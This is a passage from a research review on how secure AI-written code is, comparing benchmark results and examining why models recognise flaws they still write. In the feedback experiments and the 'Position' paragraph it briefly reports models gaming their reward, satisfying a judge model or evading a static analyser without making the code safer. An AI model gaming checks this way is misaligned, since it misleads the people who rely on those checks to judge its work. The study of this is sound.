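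Pass rates vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for the choice of cryptographic algorithm, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's logs. The overall pass rate of 56% therefore depends on the mix of flaws Veracode tested. Pass rates also vary by programming language, from 63% for Python to 30% for Java.

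### Theori's audit of whole applications

Short tasks can't reveal flaws that arise from how an application's parts fit together. In July 2026, the security firm Theori published an audit of 28 complete applications written by AI agents. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 small applications from scratch, working from either a careful specification or a casual request for "a simple board". The 28th was a large system for running websites, which AI had rewritten from an older version to make it more secure.

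Theori scanned each application once with its own product, Xint. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that the scans produced 8,827 detections. The software merged duplicates, which reduced the count to 513, and verification reduced it to 434, so the initial count would overstate the number of vulnerabilities about twentyfold.

"Confirmed" means less here than in the searches that trigger each flaw on a running machine. Theori describes every finding on its web page as "proven exploitable", but states in the report's caveats that it checked the findings against the source code and did not run them as live exploits. The count omits flaws that Xint missed, and Theori sells Xint.

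The large application accounts for 238 of the 434 findings, so the totals blend two very different results:

| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | One large rewritten application |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 |
| Users reaching data or actions they shouldn't | 22 | 66 |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 3 | 41 |
| All other types | 100 | 109 |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

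Injection flaws made up three of 196 findings in the small applications but about one in six in the large one. Theori had expected to find them everywhere and reports that they barely appeared, which is true only of the small applications. Theori didn't scan the older version of the large application, so the AI may have introduced its injection flaws or carried them over.

Resource exhaustion was the most common problem overall, with 93 findings. A typical case is a page that returns a million records to anyone who asks, which lets an attacker overload the server. Theori warns that many of these flaws matter only under certain conditions, such as a large amount of stored data. But of the 23 critical findings in the small applications, 11 involved secrets left in the code, such as a default signing key. Such a key lets an attacker forge a login.

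Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, suggests in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* why some flaws have become rare and others haven't. A SQL injection is visible in one line of code and takes one line to fix. To set a sensible limit on requests, a programmer has to know how much traffic the service should handle, and that number may not be in the code. Checking that users can edit only their own posts is simple in one place, but a large application has to apply its permission rules correctly in hundreds of places.

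Theori's and Veracode's results are hardest to reconcile on cross-site scripting. Models failed 85% of Veracode's tests for it, but Theori found almost no cases in the small applications. Popular web frameworks neutralise dangerous text by default, so a model building a whole application may get that protection, while a model filling in an isolated function doesn't. Neither company has tested this explanation.

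### Whether people do better

In December 2025, CodeRabbit published the most quoted comparison of AI-written and human code. It examined 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from open-source projects. The 320 written with AI averaged 10.83 issues each, and the 150 written by people alone averaged 6.45, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*.

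CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, used its own classification and counted issues per pull request in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. The totals include logic faults and code that is hard to maintain, so they aren't counts of vulnerabilities. AI-assisted changes had 1.57 times as many security issues as human-written ones. If the AI-assisted changes were longer, they could have had more issues per pull request without having more per line. The company's director of AI, David Loker, acknowledged that it was hard to verify who had written what, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

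*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a better-matched comparison and got a different result. It compared code that programmers had credited to AI in comments with code of similar length from the same projects, written before AI code first appeared in them. CodeQL, a static analyser, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

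The high-risk figure is more informative, because about half of all the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is seldom dangerous. But it hides differences between languages, since high-risk alerts were more common in AI code written in C and JavaScript and less common in AI code written in Java and Python. Mao and colleagues measured code that developers had chosen to keep and may have corrected, so their results reflect the combined work of AI and people, not what the models would have produced alone.

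*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions written by people with versions that AI models wrote from a description of each, using a static analyser to check them all. The first tests used older models, including GPT-3.5, and a later one gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 600 harder tasks. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

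| Language | People, all tasks | Older models, all tasks | People, hard tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

The older models did worse than people in Python and much worse in Java. In C the rates were similar, and people's code had more high-severity findings than any model's, mostly from writing past the end of a block of memory. Claude Opus 4.8's code had findings in 30.2% of the hard tasks overall, compared with 22.7% for people's. The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java.

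This comparison is biased against the AI. Improta and colleagues chose the hard tasks because at least two of the older models had produced several findings of the same type on them, but did not filter the human versions this way. The models also saw only a short description and the function's first line, while the human authors knew the whole project. Comparing rates per function favours the older models, however, because their functions were about half as long as the human ones, so the same rate means more findings per line. All the findings come from a static analyser and remain unconfirmed.

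Another approach would be to count the CVE records that trace back to AI-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) does part of this by running a detector of AI-written code on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. It finds that some types of weakness are over-represented in code that the detector attributes to AI, and that nearly identical insecure passages appear in unrelated projects. But a count of CVEs has to be compared with the share of new code that AI wrote. If AI wrote half of all new code and was responsible for half of the new CVEs, it would be no worse than people. Older code has also had more time to accumulate reports, so recent AI code will look safer than it is until researchers have examined it for as long.

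In Improta and colleagues' tests, models writing Python without human help produced less secure code than humans did, even when the model was fairly recent. The matched studies as a whole don't support the broader claim that AI code is less secure than human code.

### What has changed over time

Veracode's average has barely changed, from 55% in its first report to 56% now. The 56% covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began, so 11 new ones couldn't have changed it much. But the new models' own scores also show little progress. Six scored at most 53% and none of the other five exceeded 68%, so their average is at most 60%. Models that reason at length before answering scored somewhat better, at 56% compared with 51% for the rest.

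Other evidence suggests that the strongest models are improving. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had low rates in *SPLASH*, and recent models wrote small applications almost free of injection flaws for Theori. Unlike older models, which wrote stripped-down functions, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Python and Java functions nearly as long as the human ones, with about as many general defects. These results can all be right because models seem to have learned to avoid some familiar flaws that have a standard fix, such as SQL injection, and a benchmark's trend depends on how many of its tasks involve such flaws.

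No published rate describes ordinary programming, because nearly every benchmark picks tasks that invite security mistakes, while most everyday changes offer little opportunity for them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests from coding agents that had drawn no discussion and found that 98.53% left the number of detected vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is a net figure, so it would include a pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another.

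The total number of flaws also depends on how much code AI writes. Veracode puts AI's share at roughly half of new code in organisations that have adopted the tools. If the number of flaws per line halved while the amount of AI-written code tripled, there would still be 50% more flaws.

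## Whether a model recognises the flaws it writes

A high vulnerability rate doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge to write secure code or has it and fails to use it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites an early study by Khoury and colleagues that points to the second possibility. The study found that ChatGPT could recognise potential vulnerabilities yet often wrote code that couldn't withstand an attack. Measuring how often this happens requires testing the same model on both writing code and finding vulnerabilities.

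### Self-review of proven flaws

Blain and Noiseux ran the test that gave the generation-review asymmetry its name. They wrote 500 requests for security-sensitive code, 100 in each of five areas, and sent them to seven models. An analyser called COBALT checked the 3,500 programs and flagged 55.8% as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It varied more by area, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

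COBALT first looks for risky patterns, as other static analysers do. For some patterns it then writes the danger as a mathematical condition and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying the condition. A typical case is this line of C, which sets aside memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If the computer stores the result of the multiplication in 32 bits, any result of 2³² or more wraps round, starting again from zero. Z3 might return n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4, so the program reserves room for one number and then tries to store more than a billion. Z3 found such values for 1,055 of the findings, which Blain and Noiseux call formally proven. They also built demonstrations for seven flaws they chose, and six worked.

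The self-review test used an earlier, smaller set of 250 programs, which five models had written for 50 requests. COBALT flagged 162 of them, and Z3 proved flaws in 90. Blain and Noiseux returned each of these 90 programs to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review request timed out. The models identified 70 of the other 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own and GPT-4o identified 12 of its 18, but these samples are too small to rank the models reliably.

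Conventional tools did far worse on the same flaws. Six static analysers, including Semgrep and CodeQL, together missed 88 of the 90 (97.8%). Semgrep flagged the other two only because their code also contained a risky text-handling function. CodeQL's overflow rules look for a path from untrusted data to a dangerous operation, and a lone function that takes `n` from an unknown caller may contain no such path.

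However, the comparison was bound to favour COBALT because the list of 90 contained only flaws that COBALT had found. It left out any that the other tools catch and COBALT misses. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the analyser, and they conclude that its method should be mandatory when AI reviews security-critical code.

### The missing false-alarm rate

Blain and Noiseux compare the 78.7% recognition rate with the 55.8% flaw rate and conclude that models know about flaws they fail to avoid. But the two rates come from different sets of programs. The 55.8% covers ten times as many requests, two more models and a different version of Claude. In the smaller set, the models wrote proven flaws into 36% of their programs and recognised 79% of the ones they reviewed.

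Even in the smaller set, the main problem remains that the models reviewed no safe programs. The share of vulnerable programs flagged, *r*, was 78.7%, but the share of safe programs flagged, *f*, is unknown. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of the vulnerable programs it reviewed, which could mean that it recognises flaws very well or that it flags every program.

If a team had used self-review as a filter and discarded every program that failed, 19 of the 249 programs (7.6%) would have got through with a proven flaw, compared with 35.7% without the filter. That looks like a large gain for one extra request per program, but the number of safe programs discarded along with the flawed ones depends on the false-alarm rate, *f*. The table shows this number for several hypothetical values of *f*. It treats the 160 programs without a proven flaw as safe, although COBALT had flagged 72 of them.

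| Safe programs wrongly flagged | Safe programs discarded | Programs kept | Kept programs with a proven flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 171 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 32 | 147 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 80 | 99 | 19.2% |
| 78.7% | 126 | 53 | 35.8% |

In the last row, the model flags safe and vulnerable programs at the same rate. The team discards nearly four-fifths of its code, and the remaining programs are as likely to be vulnerable as the original set.

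An older experiment did include safe programs. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Duan and colleagues (2025) had four models write 484 Python programs, of which 369 were vulnerable, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge whether each one was vulnerable. GPT-4 was right about 74.4% of its own programs. Answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored slightly higher, because 75.2% of those programs were vulnerable.

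The detailed counts make it clear that GPT-4 could tell safe and vulnerable programs apart better than chance, although Gong and colleagues conclude that neither model could reliably identify vulnerabilities. Across all four models' programs, human reviewers considered at least 115 safe, and GPT-4 flagged 15 of these, or at most 13%. Its overall accuracy then implies that it flagged between 67% and 71% of the vulnerable ones. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 flagged about 30% of the vulnerable programs and up to 18% of the safe ones, which is close to guessing.

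The prompt named and defined the type of flaw GPT-4 should look for. Without that help, even a much newer model can struggle. In *SPLASH*, a GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer flagged 21% of insecure programs at a setting that also flagged 12% of secure ones, though other models had written the code. A missing overflow check in a short C function is a textbook flaw, so the 78.7% figure may be a poor guide to how often models recognise less familiar ones.

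### What counts as a flaw, and as recognising it

Z3's proof shows that some value of `n` would cause an overflow, assuming 32-bit arithmetic, but not that an attacker can supply that value. If the rest of the program never passes a number above 1,000, the line is harmless. On most current computers, `malloc` takes a 64-bit size, so the value from the example makes the program request about four gigabytes without an overflow.

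COBALT counts the missing check as a flaw whatever the caller does. This rule is defensible because somebody may later reuse the function in a program that accepts huge values, but it makes the asymmetry harder to interpret. A model may be answering both requests reasonably if it omits the check when asked for a simple function and mentions it when asked for every security concern.

A reviewer can also call a program vulnerable for the wrong reason. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into large software such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, counting only those whose cause they explained correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the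 flaw but described a different mechanism.

A yes-or-no score would count many of those misses as successes. Blain and Noiseux report whether the model identified each program as vulnerable, but don't say whether it had to name the flaw that Z3 had proved. If it didn't have to, the model may have flagged something else in some of the 70 programs counted as successes.

### Knowing the rules and following them

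Patir and colleagues compare models' answers to questions about secure coding with the code the models produce. Their framework, KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), begins with a quiz of 6,382 questions. A language model wrote the questions from 456 published secure-coding rules, and another checked them. One question describes a web service that returns another user's profile without checking permission, and asks whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check. Others ask whether a rule applies in a given situation, or what would follow from breaking it.

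The four main models averaged between 86.2% and 96.5% on the quiz, depending on the model and the set of rules. They did worst at explaining why breaking a rule for C or C++ creates a vulnerability. A person checked 100 of the questions and found that the answer key was right for 93.

In the framework, "actuation" means turning that knowledge into code. Patir and colleagues measure it with secure-pass@1, which counts only programs that both work and are secure. They test models on CWEval, which has 119 short programming tasks, and BaxBench, which has 392 tasks that each require writing the server side of a web application. The knowledge-actuation gap is the quiz score minus secure-pass@1. They report average gaps of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench but don't explain how they averaged the results. A plain average of the nine combinations of model and method in their main results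 gives about 39 and 72.

Subtracting a coding score from a quiz score is questionable however the scores are averaged, because the two aren't on the same scale. Guessing earns 50% on two-option questions and almost nothing on programming tasks. Harder questions or easier tasks would shrink the gap even if the models stayed the same.

A program also has many more chances to go wrong than a quiz question does. Suppose a model answers 93% of quiz questions correctly, and also applies each of the ten security rules a web application depends on correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten rules right only 48% of the time. The two scores would differ by 45 points even though the model followed each rule as reliably as it answered each question.

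The gap also includes failures unrelated to security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored 92.3% on the quiz and 34.2% on BaxBench, a gap of 58 points. About 47% of its applications didn't work, while 18% worked but were successfully attacked. The benchmark can't show whether the model would have applied the right security rules in the applications that didn't work.

Comparing models by rank avoids the problem of scale. Across ten models, those with higher quiz scores tended to write secure, working code more often, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench (the BaxBench result narrowly missed statistical significance). But nine of the ten scored between 88% and 93% on the quiz, so small differences determine most of the quiz ranking, and general ability could explain both results.

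Patir and colleagues used AI judges to check whether each working program followed the rules relevant to the attack it faced. In one task, the program had to put a visitor's text into the header of a web response, where an attacker can insert line breaks to add their own headers. SafeCoder, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to write secure code, checked only that the text was valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack worked. In another task, the same model put a visitor's text straight into a web page without any protection.

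The judges found 287 cases where a program appeared to follow the expected rules but the attack still succeeded. In another 1,100 cases, the attack failed even though the program didn't follow those rules. The judges make mistakes, and agreed with a human reviewer on about 82% of overall verdicts. Still, the header example shows how a model that has learned a rule such as "validate input" can attempt to apply it and check the wrong thing.

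KAUGE measures how well a model's knowledge of general rules carries over into the code it writes. It does not test whether the model would recognise its own mistake on a second reading, because no quiz question involves finding a flaw in a program the model has written.

### Asking the writer to check

To test whether models leave out security checks because nobody asks for them, Blain and Noiseux repeated the 50 requests with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of programs flagged fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large accounted for six of the ten and GPT-4o for four, while Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instruction mentioned overflow. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a similar result for coding agents on the SusVibes benchmark, where most working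 solutions were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

Some models respond much better. Patir and colleagues tried several ways to get GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to write secure code, and the table shows its results on CWEval.

| Method | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure | Secure programs among those that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
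| Security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| Self-critique | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| Coding agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

A reminder about security raised this model's secure-pass@1 by about 12 points, so some of its failures occurred because the plain request didn't mention security. The same reminder raised the weaker Qwen2.5-14B's score by less than two points.

For self-critique, the model criticised its own draft and then rewrote it. Many programs no longer worked after the rewrite, but almost all that still worked were secure. Compared with the plain request, self-critique reduced the number of insecure working programs from 29 to 3, while the number of secure working programs fell slightly, from 72 to 68.

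In two of the failures, the model made a change that was sensible for security but broke the task. One task required a detailed file listing from a system command. Qwen2.5-14B read the folder directly to avoid the risk of command injection, but this didn't produce the required listing. In the other task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the requested encryption method with a more modern one, and the program that had to decrypt the result couldn't read it.

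Self-critique can also leave many flaws in place. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote using self-critique, which found that only 61% were secure.

The coding agent did best. It used the same GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini model with access to files and a command line, and never saw the results of the benchmark's attacks. Patir and colleagues attribute the improvement to better software construction, since the model's knowledge hadn't changed. That explains why more programs worked, but the number of working programs that were insecure also fell, from 29 to 6. The improvement on BaxBench was smaller, from 34.2% to 41.8%.

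By KAUGE's measure, the tools cut this model's gap on short tasks from 32 points to less than one, while its quiz score stayed the same. The agent could take more steps than a model answering once, and the test didn't control for that extra work. The result fits the view that much of the asymmetry on small tasks comes from comparing a first draft with a more thorough effort. The gap for whole applications was still about 50 points.

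Models that reason at length before answering often draft the program in their reasoning, where researchers can read it. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) told two such models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, to re-read their drafts and fix any weaknesses before finishing. The share of runs that produced working but insecure code fell from 79–92% to 19–30%, depending on the model and benchmark. The starting rates are high because the test used only tasks on which the model had already written insecure code at least once. As with self-critique, more programs failed to work. On one benchmark, Qwen's failures rose from 9% to 24%.

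Han and colleagues then read the reasoning from all 187 runs that remained insecure. In 72% of them, the model had identified the vulnerability but still delivered insecure code. Sometimes it decided against a fix because the prompt didn't require one, or because another part of the system would deal with the problem. In other cases its fix was incomplete. In the other 28%, it had considered other risks but missed the flaw.

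In one run without the instruction, Qwen identified a security requirement early in its reasoning but did not apply it. The task was to build a web address by putting a user's text in front of a trusted domain, and Qwen noted that the text must not contain `#` or `?`. Its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. A user could therefore enter `evil.com#`, and software reading the address would ignore everything after the `#` and connect to evil.com. Qwen reviewed the draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered it unchanged.

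This is better evidence for the asymmetry than the 78.7%, because recognition and failure occur in the same run. But the 72% covers only failures, and it doesn't show how often the models flagged flaws that weren't there. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what determined its answer.

Models sometimes find and fix their own flaws without being prompted. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning behind programs that turned out secure and found 45 vulnerabilities in earlier drafts that the models had fixed before answering. Testing only the final program therefore counts only the flaws that such models failed to fix along the way.

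### An experiment to measure the gap

A decisive experiment would have several current models write programs after a clear warning about security. The experimenters would then use tests to set aside the programs that don't work and sort the rest into vulnerable and safe.

Next, they would make a repaired copy of each vulnerable program, changing as little as possible. Flaws are far more common in some tasks than in others, so a model could otherwise score well by flagging every program that handles passwords. With pairs, it has to distinguish the vulnerable program from the repaired one for the same task. Yang and colleagues built such pairs for their code changes and, where they could, confirmed each pair by running the same attack on the software before the change, after the change and after the repair.

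The model would then review every program in a new session, without knowing who wrote it or what kind of flaw to look for. It would get credit only if it correctly explained the cause of the flaw. Reporting the same cause in the repaired copy would count as a false alarm.

Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 working programs are vulnerable, and each is paired with a repaired copy. The model flags only the vulnerable version in 20 pairs, only the repaired copy in 4, and both or neither in 6. A model that was guessing would flag only the vulnerable version as often as only the repaired copy, so subtracting 4 from 20 cancels the effect of guessing and leaves 16. About 16% of the model's working programs would then contain a flaw that it could recognise but hadn't avoided. The 30% vulnerability rate is also a share of working programs, so the model could recognise the flaw in roughly half of its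 vulnerable programs.

A precise estimate would need a sample much larger than 89 programs. Even if every program counts as independent evidence, a result of 78.7% from 89 programs is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 86%.

Finally, the experimenters would repeat the writing stage, letting the model use as much computation for drafting and revising as it had used for writing and reviewing combined. If the 16% fell close to zero, the asymmetry would be mostly due to the model using too little computation when it writes. If it stayed near 16%, the model would be failing to apply its ability to detect flaws to its own writing, even with the extra computation.

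## Why finding and avoiding flaws come apart

There are five main explanations for why models are better at finding flaws than avoiding them. All five could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Some of the gap might close with better training or a larger budget for writing code, and some might remain however good the models become.

### One flaw is enough for a finder

Suppose a program has 100 points where a model could introduce a vulnerability, with an independent 1% chance at each. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such programs contain at least one flaw. Now suppose a model searches a program with ten flaws and has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. It finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, though it finds all ten only about once in a thousand tries. In this example, a model needs much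 higher accuracy at each point to write a program without flaws than to find one flaw in a program that has several.

If this is the main cause, the finder's advantage should disappear when it has to find every flaw. Semgrep's 2026 test fits that prediction, since about 70% of the plain models' reports were correct but the models missed around 90% of the known flaws. The gap between finding and avoiding flaws should also grow with the size of the program. In the KAUGE tests, a coding agent nearly closed the gap on short tasks but not on whole web applications.

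But real errors aren't independent. *SPLASH* found that a model that writes an insecure program for a task usually writes only insecure ones for it. Suppose a model always gets one of the 100 points wrong and never errs at the other 99. Its average error rate is still 1%, but every program has a flaw, and asking for another draft doesn't help. Likewise, a finder that always catches the same five of the ten flaws still averages one half, but more runs won't find a sixth. The arithmetic therefore explains why the gap exists, but not how much extra effort would help either side.

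### Repeated attempts and an oracle

A team searching for flaws can run a model hundreds of times and use crashes to identify the runs that worked. A model writing code often gets one draft and no security test. If this difference in resources explains why models are better at finding flaws than avoiding them, giving the model that writes the code more rounds of revision and a reliable security test should close the gap.

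Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for the short tasks in CWEval and revised them over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. One kind came from the researchers' own system, FALCON, in which a model writes scripts that attack the program. FALCON runs the scripts, records what happens, and applies fixed rules to detect successful attacks, with a model judging the unclear cases. For each kind of feedback, the table compares the programs' improvement as measured by that feedback with their improvement on the benchmark's own tests, which the feedback never used.

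| Feedback to the writer | Rise in programs the feedback judged secure | Rise in secure-pass@1 on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run by FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Static analysis (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model's opinion of the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

All four gave the writer the same number of rounds, so extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement. The writer needed a reliable way to tell whether an attempt had worked. When the feedback was a model's opinion, the writer learned to satisfy that model without making the programs safer. The model-written tests ran the code, but the model also had to specify the correct output, and it could get that wrong.

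FALCON's judge has an easier task because it only decides whether one recorded run broke a security rule. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of such records correctly, but only 61% of programs from their source code.

With FALCON's feedback, secure-pass@1 rose from 61% to 87%, removing about two-thirds of the shortfall. Han and colleagues got a similar result with another kind of outside help, a system called SecReason that scans the code a model drafts in its reasoning and inserts a warning when a security rule matches. On tasks where the models had previously written vulnerable code, the share of runs producing secure, working programs rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The rules, which Han and colleagues had calibrated on a body of code, can warn only about flaws somebody has anticipated.

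Both experiments suggest that much of the gap on short tasks comes from the lack of specific feedback while writing. Neither gave a finder and a writer the same amount of compute, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain if they had.

### What training rewards

Models learn to program partly from public code, much of which is insecure. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes working but insecure code as the "path of least resistance" for these models. If so, models are likely to repeat mistakes that are common in public code.

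Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one such mistake, in a short JavaScript program that serves files from a public folder. The important line is:

```javascript
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
```

The code joins the public folder's location to the path a visitor requests and resolves any `..`, which means "go up one folder". A visitor who requests `/../../etc/passwd` can thus read a system file outside the public folder. Web browsers usually remove the `..` before sending a request, so a developer who tries the attack in a browser may see it fail and conclude that the code is safe. An attacker can use software that sends the path unchanged.

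This pattern first appeared around 2010 and spread through tutorials and forums. Akhoundali and colleagues ran attacks to confirm that 1,756 GitHub projects were vulnerable to it. When they asked chatbots for a program of this kind, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw, as did 56 of 80 when they asked for secure code. Asking for secure code helps less if the model has learned the unsafe version as the normal way to write the program.

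Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would produce that pattern, but so would tasks that any programmer finds difficult.

Researchers could separate these causes by training the same model with and without the unsafe code. Xia and Alalfi (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Taught by the Flawed*. A static analyser flagged about 6% of 113,811 public Python functions. They trained one model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones, then gave both models five tasks. Most of the answers didn't work, so their security was impossible to judge. The clearest difference was in a database lookup, where the first model pasted the user's name into the query and the second used a placeholder. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

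Patir and colleagues found that models shown a vulnerable function in a prompt did not reproduce its flaw. They tested 200 functions covering 75 types of weakness. This is reassuring about assistants that read old code, but seeing one example in a prompt is very different from training on thousands.

Training can also favour unsafe code if it rewards a model only for passing ordinary tests, because the model gets no reward for adding a check that those tests never exercise. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, therefore trained a vulnerability detector and rewarded a coding model when the detector found nothing wrong. Since an empty program would always pass, they also rewarded the model for keeping its code similar in length and structure to what it had written before training. A combined score for security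 and working code rose by about 10%, whereas earlier training methods had often lowered it, by 14% to 54%.

The gain supports the idea that ordinary training neglects security and shows that skill at detecting flaws can improve how models write code. But the quality of a reward depends on the accuracy of its detector, and on benchmarks of known flaws, about 41% of the programs this detector flagged were safe. Le and colleagues also trained models with several kinds of security reward. All the models learned to score well on their own reward, but those trained with FALCON did better on the hidden tests than those trained with a static analyser or a learned detector.

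Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suspect that some trained models have learned to avoid patterns that analysers flag without becoming much safer. In their example, a model trained with SVEN wrote code that unpacked a visitor's data using a function that can execute commands hidden in the data. CodeQL reported no vulnerability, but another analyser and GPT-4o flagged the code.

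### Knowledge that models don't apply

A model may have learned the right rule and still not apply it unless something in the request prompts it to. Blain and Noiseux explain their self-review results this way, and suggest that training a model to review code for security doesn't reliably teach it to write secure code.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by telling models which risks a task involved. One model read the task and listed the types of weakness likely to arise. The model writing the code received that list, with standard descriptions and advice from the CWE catalogue. The table shows the share of successful results on three benchmarks, which define success differently.

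| Benchmark and models | Plain request | Request for secure code | Relevant risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, six commercial models | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, six open models, best of ten attempts | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

CyberNative exaggerates the improvement in the first row, which makes the problem look like little more than forgetfulness. Some of its tasks request an unsafe function, such as C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that there is room for it. A model that uses `strcpy` in those tasks may simply be following instructions. CyberNative's results also depend on a small AI judge, trained on the same collection, that agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated programs. The improvements were much smaller on the other two benchmarks, which run the programs and attack them.

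In control experiments by Xu and colleagues, four smaller open models produced safe code on CyberNative 91% of the time when told the relevant risks, compared with 44% when told risks chosen at random. Given only the names of the relevant risks, with no advice on how to avoid them, the models still produced safe code 88% of the time. They could evidently avoid a risk once it was named. When they had to diagnose and repair their own drafts, they produced safe code only 55% of the time.

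A large part of the difficulty therefore seems to be deciding which danger applies. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) is consistent with this. Almost all of the 20 models it tested were good at recognizing whether code was vulnerable but still tended to write vulnerable code. They were much worse at naming the type of flaw. All but one of the open models scored below 27% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

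*SPLASH* draws its evidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of a program. The researchers showed a model its own code and asked it to copy the code out, making any changes needed for security, then repeated the request for style. A line that the model was much less likely to copy in the security review than in the style review was probably one it would have changed for security reasons. In 51% of insecure programs, the line with the largest difference was the vulnerable one, compared with 9% for a random guess. The model's uncertainty while writing pointed to the right line only 5% of the time. A model could thus write a flaw with confidence and still respond to it when reading the code. The test covered only flaws that a static analyser had also located, so it is weaker evidence about missing checks.

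However, a model can recall security in general and still write insecure code. Han and colleagues tested six models that reveal their reasoning and searched that reasoning for words such as "secure" and "vulnerability". Among working programs whose reasoning contained such words, between 5% and 61% were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning behind secure programs was usually somewhat more likely to contain these words, but a word search doesn't distinguish careful analysis from a passing remark. The models typically finished the draft well before the end of their reasoning, so they had time to reconsider it.

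*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in four small models. Asking for secure code raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7% to 18%, and the share of functions containing a recognisable check from 23% to 39%. At least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check didn't contain one. But more than a quarter of all functions were unfinished stubs, so weak programming probably explains many of these failures.

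Models can overestimate the security of their own code even when asked about it directly, which suggests that they need more than the right question to apply what they know. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models to estimate the probability that each of their programs was secure, then measured calibration, or how well the estimates matched the results. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were on average about 46 points too high, Qwen3-Coder-Next's about 40 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 24.

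Siddiq and colleagues' scoring inflates these gaps. They told the models to assume that their code worked, but counted every program that didn't work as insecure. Calibration improved when they left those programs out. Two of the models are also old. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a model will recognise flaws in its own code whenever somebody asks. Asking a model for one number may prompt much less analysis than asking it for a security review.

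### Facts the writer never sees

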